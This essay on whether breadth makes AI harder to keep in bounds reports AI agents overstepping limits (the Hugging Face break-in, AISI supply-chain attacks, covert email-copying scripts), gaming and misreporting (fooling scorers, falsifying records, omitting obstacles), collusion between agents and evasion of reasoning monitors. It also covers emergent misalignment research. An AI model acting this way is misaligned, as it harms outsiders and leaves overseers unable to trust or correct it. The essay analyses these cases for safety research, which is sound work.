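*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Langosco and colleagues, describes an agent trained to play *CoinRun*, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent's objective was well stated, since it earned a reward only for getting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still jumped over obstacles skilfully, but it ran to the end of the level and often left the coin behind.

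As with the agent that collected keys instead of opening chests, pursuing either of two goals earned the same rewards in training. The mistake became much rarer when the researchers moved the coin in even a small share of the training levels. That remedy was easy in *CoinRun* because they knew which two goals to separate, but the developers of a language model may not know which unintended goals to look for.

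Each agent could only play its game, so a system doesn't have to be general to depart from its makers' purpose. But being confined to a game limited the damage. The boat's fires couldn't hurt anyone, whereas many agents in 2026 work on computers connected to other people's.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. To solve one, an agent must exploit a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), agents were told to use only that flaw and warned that they would fail if they used another method. Two of the three investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

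The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the problems were impossible to solve by the permitted method. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test included 198 problems that none of the company's models had ever solved, and that 93% of the problems the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them offline and isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, running their own code on dozens of the company's servers and taking passwords and a limited amount of private data. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and most or all of the others were copies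 of the released model GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had already worked out their flags by a forbidden shortcut. They had also read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got the flags. So they tried to use Hugging Face's files to find out how to fool the scorer. OpenAI says its own version of the scorer never made this check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

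Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer and were less interested in stealing answers. They looked at the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. The numbers are rough, because an AI model sorted the reasoning into these overlapping categories and the investigators had little time to check its work.

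LeCun's remark that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" is only partly right. OpenAI did ask them to hack, but it also told them which program to attack and which flaw to use. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that considered the attack on Hugging Face part of its task. One reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

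A few agents held back. One called the activity malicious and stayed out, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher as manipulative. But more than 90% of the 533 agents using the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. Only three to six agents appear to have considered telling a human, and none did. The agents often recognised the limit and crossed it anyway, so clearer instructions alone might not have stopped them.

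Training may have made this behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during the run, and that training had reinforced them. One agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward. If cheating often earns rewards, a model may learn to cheat even though every instruction forbids it. The break-in could be partly a fault of training, as in *CoinRun*, and partly a harmful way of pursuing an ordinary goal.

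### Agents that gave up their own tasks

Some of the agents did things that are hard to explain by their assigned tasks. They volunteered for experiments that might end their own runs and could help only the others. In one exchange, an agent hesitated to give up its remaining time, and another pressed it to keep its promise because the information would "save hundreds". The first agent seems to have gone ahead. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and tried to gain access and information that might be useful to the group.

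No person had given the agents the goal of helping the group, so this is the best hint in the incident of a goal that came from the machines, though there are more ordinary explanations. An agent with an impossible task had little to lose by helping, and some agents said so in their reasoning. OpenAI had also trained its models to work in teams on other tasks, and it believes the unauthorised cooperation grew out of that training. On this account, the agents resembled the *CoinRun* agent, which kept doing what had worked in training after the situation had changed. The group was also still mainly trying to pass the test that people had set.

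These agents didn't behave as if they valued their own survival above everything. That fits LeCun's view that machines have no survival instinct, but it doesn't refute instrumental convergence, because agents with impossible tasks had little to gain by staying on.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI and too much material to read themselves, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to search about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded two of the most important questions, how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

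### Whether anyone could stop them

People eventually stopped the agents, but it took them a long time to realise they needed to. An OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board in late May. The people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face shut out the remaining attackers on 13 July. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own systems and gained full control of a research cluster before a security alert on 19 July led the company to start shutting down the tests.

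At a conference in November, Stuart Russell called these events a "significant loss of control" and warned that something similar could easily happen in financial markets, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI could still stop the agents, so this wasn't a loss of control in the strict sense. But that didn't help Hugging Face while nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack.

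The agents also tampered with evidence that people would need in order to notice such an attack. At least 96 of the records contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently all as small experiments. The agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators found little sign that they wanted to deceive people, but the false entries would also mislead anyone who read them.

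OpenAI ran the hacking test without many of the safeguards it uses with customers. It later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, and found that these could reduce the tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, the company has an interest in this conclusion, and it had improved its monitoring with hindsight.

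Even so, a hundredfold reduction would mean that people can do a great deal to control an agent beyond choosing its goal. But it might not be enough when there are many agents. If, without safeguards, one agent in 50 broke into other systems, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in 5,000, and a company that launched 50,000 agents should still expect ten to do it.

### Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute

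A second case came to light the same month. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI, was using simulated computer networks to measure how well seven models could hack. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs, in 10 of which an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions AISI counted, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

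In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created several fake identities to pressure one of the project's maintainers to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence that any of the attempts caused real harm.

According to AISI, the agent was trying to complete its task, and deception was a by-product. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the folk-tale spirits who grant wishes in ways the wisher didn't intend.

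Unlike the agents at OpenAI, these had not escaped. AISI had given them access to the internet and switched off filters that normally block hacking, to see the most they could do. It had not told them to leave real people alone because it hadn't thought that necessary. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the problem without going beyond the task. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. AISI is unsure how far the agents understood that the people were real.

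Later tests addressed the question of missing instructions. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, AISI put it through simulated hacking tasks with imaginary targets. Astra carried out an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain (code that other programs depend on) in 29.2% of runs, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none of a smaller set. In some runs, Astra went ahead even though AISI had told it that anything not listed was off limits. Its reasoning sometimes mentioned the limit but discounted it because the action seemed harmless or because nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

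OpenAI, by contrast, found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The results could both be correct, because OpenAI used its own set of tests, while AISI looked at one kind of task and left out OpenAI's usual safeguards. Astra may also have detected that AISI's targets were simulated, in which case its behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. The disagreement makes it hard to claim that newer models are steadily getting better or worse at staying within their authorised scope.

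### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation and for telling users what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In some tests, the model inaccurately described its own actions.

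The model was also less likely to leave a job unfinished, a fault OpenAI calls "model laziness". But it sometimes kept going without asking permission and used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to get an agent to keep working when it meets obstacles and still stay within its limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*.

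This problem is more ordinary than a machine rejecting its makers' goals. A user who asks an agent to repair a program wants it to try again after an error message. The same persistence becomes dangerous when the obstacle is a restriction that somebody put there on purpose. The July agents also seldom gave up, even on problems they had judged impossible.

This trade-off need not be permanent, since a good employee can be both persistent and careful. OpenAI has begun rewarding models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company kept the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra and planned to train it further with rewards for the right behaviour.

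In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. In the company's own report, which Zvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its accounts of its work. A user who reads only the agent's summary might therefore not learn that something had gone wrong.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is also evidence that people still had control where it mattered. The company's tests found the fault before release, and it gave up the product as a result. That protection depends on how good the tests are and on whether a company under commercial pressure is willing to act on the results.

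### How much a collection of incidents can show

No one can calculate from these incidents how often AI agents misbehave. The most detailed accounts come from hacking tests, in which people had asked for aggressive behaviour, removed safeguards and sometimes set impossible problems. An agent that prepares invoices rarely works under those conditions.

Companies also choose much of what the public learns. The security firm Manifold has collected 59 public reports, from July 2025 to September 2026, of agents taking harmful actions that their operators didn't intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that only 24% of those reports fully disclosed the root cause. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, counts 80 incidents at that company alone, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Neither count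 includes the times agents did similar work without trouble.

The incidents still disprove the claim that human-set goals make a system safe. People set the task in both July cases, and the agents attacked outsiders in both. Clear exceptions disprove a universal claim whether agents misbehave in one run in five or one in 50,000, although the rate matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to use them.

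Goals a system sets for itself can therefore also be dangerous, if these include intermediate goals. The agents came up with the break-in in the OpenAI case and the fake identities in the AISI case without being asked, as steps toward goals that people had chosen. Developers can't simply forbid this, since agents need to choose some steps themselves.

The case that AI systems choose their own final goals is much weaker, and a later incident comes closest to supporting it. On 17 October, an OpenAI research model in training was supposed to write a document about health and fitness priorities. Partway through, the agent replaced the record of its work with a summary, as agents do when the record grows too long. The summary described the task correctly, but the agent began looking for a program about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned, and then prepared scripts that would secretly copy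 outgoing email to an outside address (Cornelißen, 2026, *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie*). OpenAI's monitoring caught the scripts, which never ran.

Secretly copying someone's email doesn't help produce a fitness document, so the agent wasn't doing it to complete its assigned task. But the behaviour looks at least as much like confusion as ambition, since the agent had apparently lost track of its task and invented another. OpenAI is uncertain of the cause, but thinks it may be training models to resist prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. A single run can't show that the model had a lasting wish to read people's email.

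### How to recognise a self-chosen end

To find out whether an agent has a final goal of its own, researchers would have to determine whether it pursues something for its own sake or only because its current task requires it. Suppose an agent keeps trying to obtain administrator passwords. The table shows how we would expect it to respond to several changes if the passwords are only a means, and if they are a final goal.

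| What researchers change | Passwords as a means | Passwords as an end |
|---|---|---|
| They cancel the task | The agent stops looking | It keeps looking |
| They offer an easier, permitted way to finish | It takes the easier way | It still looks for passwords |
| They assign unrelated work for which passwords are useless | It ignores them | It looks for them again |
| They make the search spoil the assigned work | It usually gives up the search | It accepts worse work |

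Passwords are useful for many different goals, an example of instrumental convergence, so testing whether an agent seeks them only as a means to its assigned task requires some tasks where they are useless, such as correcting the spelling of a poem. If the agent looked for passwords in 40 of 100 hacking tasks and one of 100 spelling tasks, it was probably seeking them as a means. If it looked for them in 40 of the hacking tasks and 38 of the spelling tasks, after researchers had told it not to, their usefulness for the task would not explain its behavior.

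The result might still reflect a habit. The *CoinRun* agent ran to the right in level after level, but few people would say it had chosen that as a goal. An agent acting out of habit tends to repeat the same actions, whereas one pursuing a goal should find another route when researchers block the first. It would be even more worrying if the agent did this only when it saw no sign of being watched. Researchers would also have to check whether training had rewarded the behaviour. If it had, people would have instilled the goal by accident, which would be no less dangerous but easier to trace and correct.

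The known cases meet only parts of this test. The July agents acted against instructions and tried new routes when old ones failed, but they sought things closely tied to their assigned problems. The email scripts were unrelated to the assigned work, but there is no sign that the agent returned to the idea in other tasks. If the same model had prepared to copy email to the same address while balancing accounts, translating a letter and planning a holiday, the behavior would be hard to explain without a goal that nobody had given it.

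Outside researchers have started to look for something similar. In November, OpenAI agreed to let six people from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, work inside the company for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi lists the claims the team will assess: that training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers, that demanding tests can't provoke models to do so, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Evidence against any of these claims would be more informative than another break-in during a hacking test.

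Evidence in their favour will be harder to interpret, because models increasingly recognise when people are testing them. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. In December, OpenAI acknowledged that models can adapt their answers to a test, and that deliberately provoking failures doesn't reveal how often they happen in real use, according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026). The company therefore combines fixed tests with adversarial ones and with monitoring of real work, where a model has less reason to suspect a test.

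## Whether breadth makes a system harder to keep within bounds

A general-purpose system is harder to test than a narrow one, and training it to do one task badly can make it behave badly on others. But its broad knowledge lets it understand instructions and ordinary limits that a narrow system can't represent. Breadth probably does less harm by itself than by multiplying the harm a competent, autonomous system can do.

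### What 3,000 clean tests prove

An AI program that makes no serious mistakes when a hospital tests it on 3,000 medical scans might still make some later. If it made a serious mistake once in 10,000 scans on average, it would get through 3,000 without one about three times in four.

A simple rule gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after such a result. If a program fails each test with probability *p*, and one result doesn't affect another, the chance that it passes all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have yet to see a particular complication, and treats 3/*n* as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval when *n* is above 30. After 3,000 clean scans, the hospital can therefore be 95%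 confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Lowering that limit to 1 in a million would take three million clean scans.

The rule holds only if the tests resemble later use. A hospital can come close to this with an AI that reads scans by testing it on a random sample of last year's scans, since next year's patients will mostly be similar. A new scanner could make later scans differ from the test scans, but staff would know about the change and could repeat the tests.

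A company could also test a chatbot on a random sample of last month's requests. If next month's requests were of the same kinds in the same proportions, the rule would work as well for the chatbot as for the scan reader. But people keep finding new uses for a general-purpose system. Suppose 5% of next month's requests are of kinds nobody tested. If the chatbot failed at all of them, its overall failure rate would be about 5%, or 50 times the limit the company thought it had established. It probably wouldn't do that badly, but 3,000 tests without a failure on other tasks can't rule it out.

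A system can also have a low average failure rate but fail often at one kind of task. If the company spread its 3,000 tests evenly over 100 kinds of task, it would have only 30 tests of each, and the failure rate for any one kind could be as high as 10%. That rate might be acceptable for writing limericks but not for answering questions about drug overdoses.

Some language models can also recognise a test and behave differently during it, which a scan reader can't do.

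Developers can avoid part of the difficulty by giving a broad system a narrow job, as Drexler proposed with his translation service. If people use the system only to translate, developers need to test only translation. How hard a system is to test depends more on how many things people use it for than on how much it knows. But developers also have to keep training from affecting the system's behavior outside its job, which has proved difficult with language models.

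### How bad code led to bad advice

In February 2025, researchers reported that training a language model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers on other subjects. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, gives a fuller account.

The researchers took GPT-4o, a finished model, and trained it further (fine-tuned it) on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As they expected, the model then wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests.

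They also asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave harmful answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, suggested that a bored user look through the medicine cabinet for pills that would make them woozy, and suggested that someone tired of their husband hire a killer. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of harmful answers rose to about 50%.

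Betley and colleagues trained several other models to find out what had caused this. Models trained on secure code did not become harmful in the same way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. A third group, trained to comply with harmful requests, did so but didn't volunteer harmful advice on unrelated subjects. The insecure-code models, by contrast, usually still refused openly harmful requests.

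The flawed code was therefore not enough to cause the change. Betley and colleagues suggest that the important factor was the apparent intent behind the examples, since a programmer who quietly gives a customer dangerous code is either malicious or very careless. Flawed code isn't necessary either, since the same change occurred, though less consistently, when they trained a model to continue number sequences with numbers such as 666. Other researchers produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and those models gave harmful answers up to 40% of the time.

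The best explanation so far is that a language model uses many of the same internal features for different tasks. A feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept or style. In work that Betley and colleagues review, researchers found a feature they called a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, which then became active when people asked about other topics. In effect, the model had learned to imitate a malicious character who, among other things, writes insecure code.

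But training could in principle have produced a model that was harmful only when it wrote code. *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (on the website Intelligibberish, 2026) describes experiments in which a general tendency to be harmful fitted the training examples better than a narrow one and was harder to disturb. If that account is right, training favours "be harmful" because it is a simpler pattern than "be harmful, but only in code".

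*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's existing safety training. This can't fully explain the effect, because Betley and colleagues also found it in a model that had never had any safety training. However, they had to pose their questions to that model as programming tasks, which made it harder to distinguish harmful answers from ordinary bad code.

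Few companies would deliberately train a model on thousands of malicious answers, but many reward cheating by accident. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also began to misbehave in other ways, including deception and sabotage. The misbehaviour spread much less when Anthropic told the models during training that cheating was allowed. This fits the earlier result that training on bad code did little damage when the code had been requested for a security class. OpenAI found that it had rewarded cheating while training a model that later helped to attack Hugging Face, but nobody has shown that the attack happened because cheating had led to wider misbehaviour.

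These experiments are the best evidence that breadth itself makes a system harder to keep within bounds. A chess engine trained on terrible moves would only play chess badly, but a company that fine-tunes a language model for one task may have to check how it behaves on all other tasks.

Still, breadth alone doesn't produce the effect. It was almost absent in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, which could discuss nearly as many subjects as GPT-4o but were less capable. In most model families that other researchers tested, larger models gave harmful answers more often, so competence seems to matter too. One group also found that the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the training examples were insecure, which suggests a few bad examples in a large collection wouldn't be enough.

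Good behaviour can spread as well. A short period of training on harmless examples greatly reduced the problem, even when the examples came from one unrelated subject. Links between tasks that let one bad lesson cause widespread damage can also make that damage easier to repair, if somebody notices it.

The researchers measured what models wrote, not what the models did, and Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may not predict harm in practice. A chatbot that recommends murder to one user and sedatives to another is alarming, but the team describes this behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal.

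### What a broad system can understand

Breadth can also make a system safer. A narrow program can follow only the limits that its makers have given it a way to represent. The program that deletes a website's photographs to make the pages load faster might have data about file sizes and loading times, but none about why anyone would want a picture of their product. A language model can work out without being told that the owner wants to keep the photographs, and can ask if it is unsure.

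Ordinary instructions depend on this kind of knowledge. Suppose a shop owner tells an assistant to email every customer about a sale, except people who have complained recently. One customer wrote last week that her parcel had arrived late but she loved the coat. A program that searches for the word "complaint" has no good way to classify her message, but a language model can make a sensible guess.

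The same knowledge covers many of the unwritten limits that employers expect staff to respect, such as leaving strangers' bookings alone. A system trained on a vast amount of human writing has at least come across most of them. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, the model could refuse for sensible reasons partly because its training had covered medicine and morality as well as the wording of the request.

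### The car that didn't expect jaywalkers

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), traces what the system did second by second.

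The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

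Uber's self-driving software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, because a false alarm could make the car brake violently. By the end of that second, the car couldn't stop in time, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard to make a crash less severe. The software sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

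The software could represent vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians, but it lacked a child's background knowledge that people sometimes cross in the middle of a road, and that changing your mind about what something is doesn't erase its past. A broader system might have had that knowledge.

But the crash is only modest evidence that breadth would have helped. Uber later repaired the software without making it broader, by having it keep an object's history after reclassifying it. Even a system with a complete understanding of pedestrians would not have helped if it had taken several seconds to work out what to do.

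The car already had a human operator with plenty of general knowledge. Uber relied on her to take over in emergencies, but she was looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and gave her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk management and weak supervision of operators. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking.

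A system can understand a limit and still not respect it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and then joined it. A narrow program could not have made that mistake, because it could not have represented the scope of its task. As systems become broader, failures to understand limits may therefore give way to failures to respect them. A failure to understand is often easier to fix, because engineers can add the missing case once they know about it. To fix a failure to respect limits, they have to change what the system gives weight to, and a system that knows enough about its overseers may be able to hide that the fix hasn't worked.

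### How European law treats breadth

The European Union's AI Act combines two ways of deciding which AI needs strict rules. For most systems, the rules depend on how people use them. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring, and classifies others as high-risk. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, high-risk systems include safety components of products such as medical devices, and systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a school place. AI that only reads medical scans can therefore face strict rules. Lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and lending, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

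This method works badly for a model that has no particular use, so the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It defines one as a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many other products. Because breadth is hard to measure, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a rough substitute. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

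The Commission calls the amount of computing used in training an "imperfect proxy" and allows exceptions in both directions. A model that can only play chess, predict the weather or transcribe speech doesn't count as general-purpose, even if its training took 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

Companies that offer general-purpose models have duties that are mostly about providing information. They must document their models, publish a summary of the training material, and explain each model's abilities and limits to other companies that build products with it. They must also have a policy on copyright.

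Duties aimed directly at safety begin at a higher threshold. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, because such a model probably matches the most advanced ones. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company can try to show that its model doesn't pose this risk, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as posing it. Companies with systemic-risk models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

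The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October, the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, though a request did not mean that a company had broken the law (Arab 48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

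In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about that year's safety incidents, including how they had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter calling for full enforcement. The letter's signatories, including Stuart Russell, point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check those declarations.

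The threshold for systemic risk may already be out of date. France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies, and Bengio was among the experts who supported revising it (Bertuzzi (2025), *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, and the Commission had not committed to changing it (Bertuzzi (2026), *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). As more models pass 10<sup>25</sup>, passing it becomes weaker evidence that a model is among the most advanced.

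European lawmakers therefore seem to have assumed that breadth alone calls for transparency, and that breadth combined with great competence calls for safety measures. Neither the definition nor the threshold depends on how autonomously a system acts, although the Commission may consider autonomy when it designates a model. So the same duties can apply to a model whether a company turns it into a chatbot that only answers questions or an agent that runs for hours.

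The assumption that only broad models pose systemic risk is reasonable for chess programs but less so for chemistry programs. A program that designs molecules but can't generate language would probably fall outside the general-purpose rules, even if it could list thousands of poisons, as one drug-discovery program did. Other laws forbid chemical weapons, but they don't require the program's developer to test it for systemic risk.

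The rules on fine-tuning also fit poorly with what Betley and colleagues found. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a model developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Training on 6,000 short answers uses a minute fraction of that, yet it made GPT-4o harmful on subjects unrelated to the training. The exemption spares thousands of small firms paperwork, and most fine-tuning is probably harmless, but the amount of computing is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model's behaviour.

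A newer provision deals with breadth more directly. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI that generates sexual images of real people without their consent. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a general-purpose image tool can break this rule even if its makers intended it for something else. The tool breaks the rule if its makers lack adequate safeguards and users could foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without much technical work. Lawmakers thus accepted that people may use a broad system for purposes its makers didn't intend.

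### Breadth as a multiplier

Researchers could test whether breadth is itself dangerous by comparing two agents with the same permissions and the same skill at a particular job, one of which could also do many other things. They could count how often each agent went beyond its job. Without such a comparison, they have to rely on known cases, and in most of those the broad system was also more competent or more autonomous than the narrow one.

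Suppose a narrow agent handles 1,000 invoices and makes one serious mistake. A broad agent, just as reliable, handles 1,000 invoices and 9,000 other jobs, and makes ten serious mistakes. It does ten times as much harm only because it does ten times as much work, and ten narrow agents sharing that work would have made as many mistakes in total.

The broad agent would still be the greater worry in one respect, because a fault in a single model can affect all ten jobs at once, while ten separately built programs are unlikely to go wrong in the same week. Training a model on bad code, for example, also led it to give bad advice about medicine and marriage. This danger comes from breadth, but a company could reduce it by using different models for different jobs.

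The harm from any of these faults depends mainly on what the system can do without approval. If a hospital's general assistant only drafts text, an error nobody tested for gives a doctor a bad paragraph, which she may or may not notice. If the assistant can also change prescriptions, write to patients and delete records, the same error can do damage in all three ways before anyone checks its output. An assistant without those permissions would be safer than Knight Capital's trading program was, despite being far broader.

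Breadth therefore seems mainly to multiply the danger from a system's competence and autonomy. A broad system that is weak or can't act has few ways to cause a disaster, while a narrow one can do serious damage if it acts quickly and nobody stops it. When a system is both competent and autonomous, breadth lets it do more kinds of harm and gives it more ways around a barrier, including ways its makers never thought to block. A smaller problem is that breadth on its own makes a system's behavior harder to predict. A company can manage much of that uncertainty by restricting what the system may do, but only while the restrictions hold.
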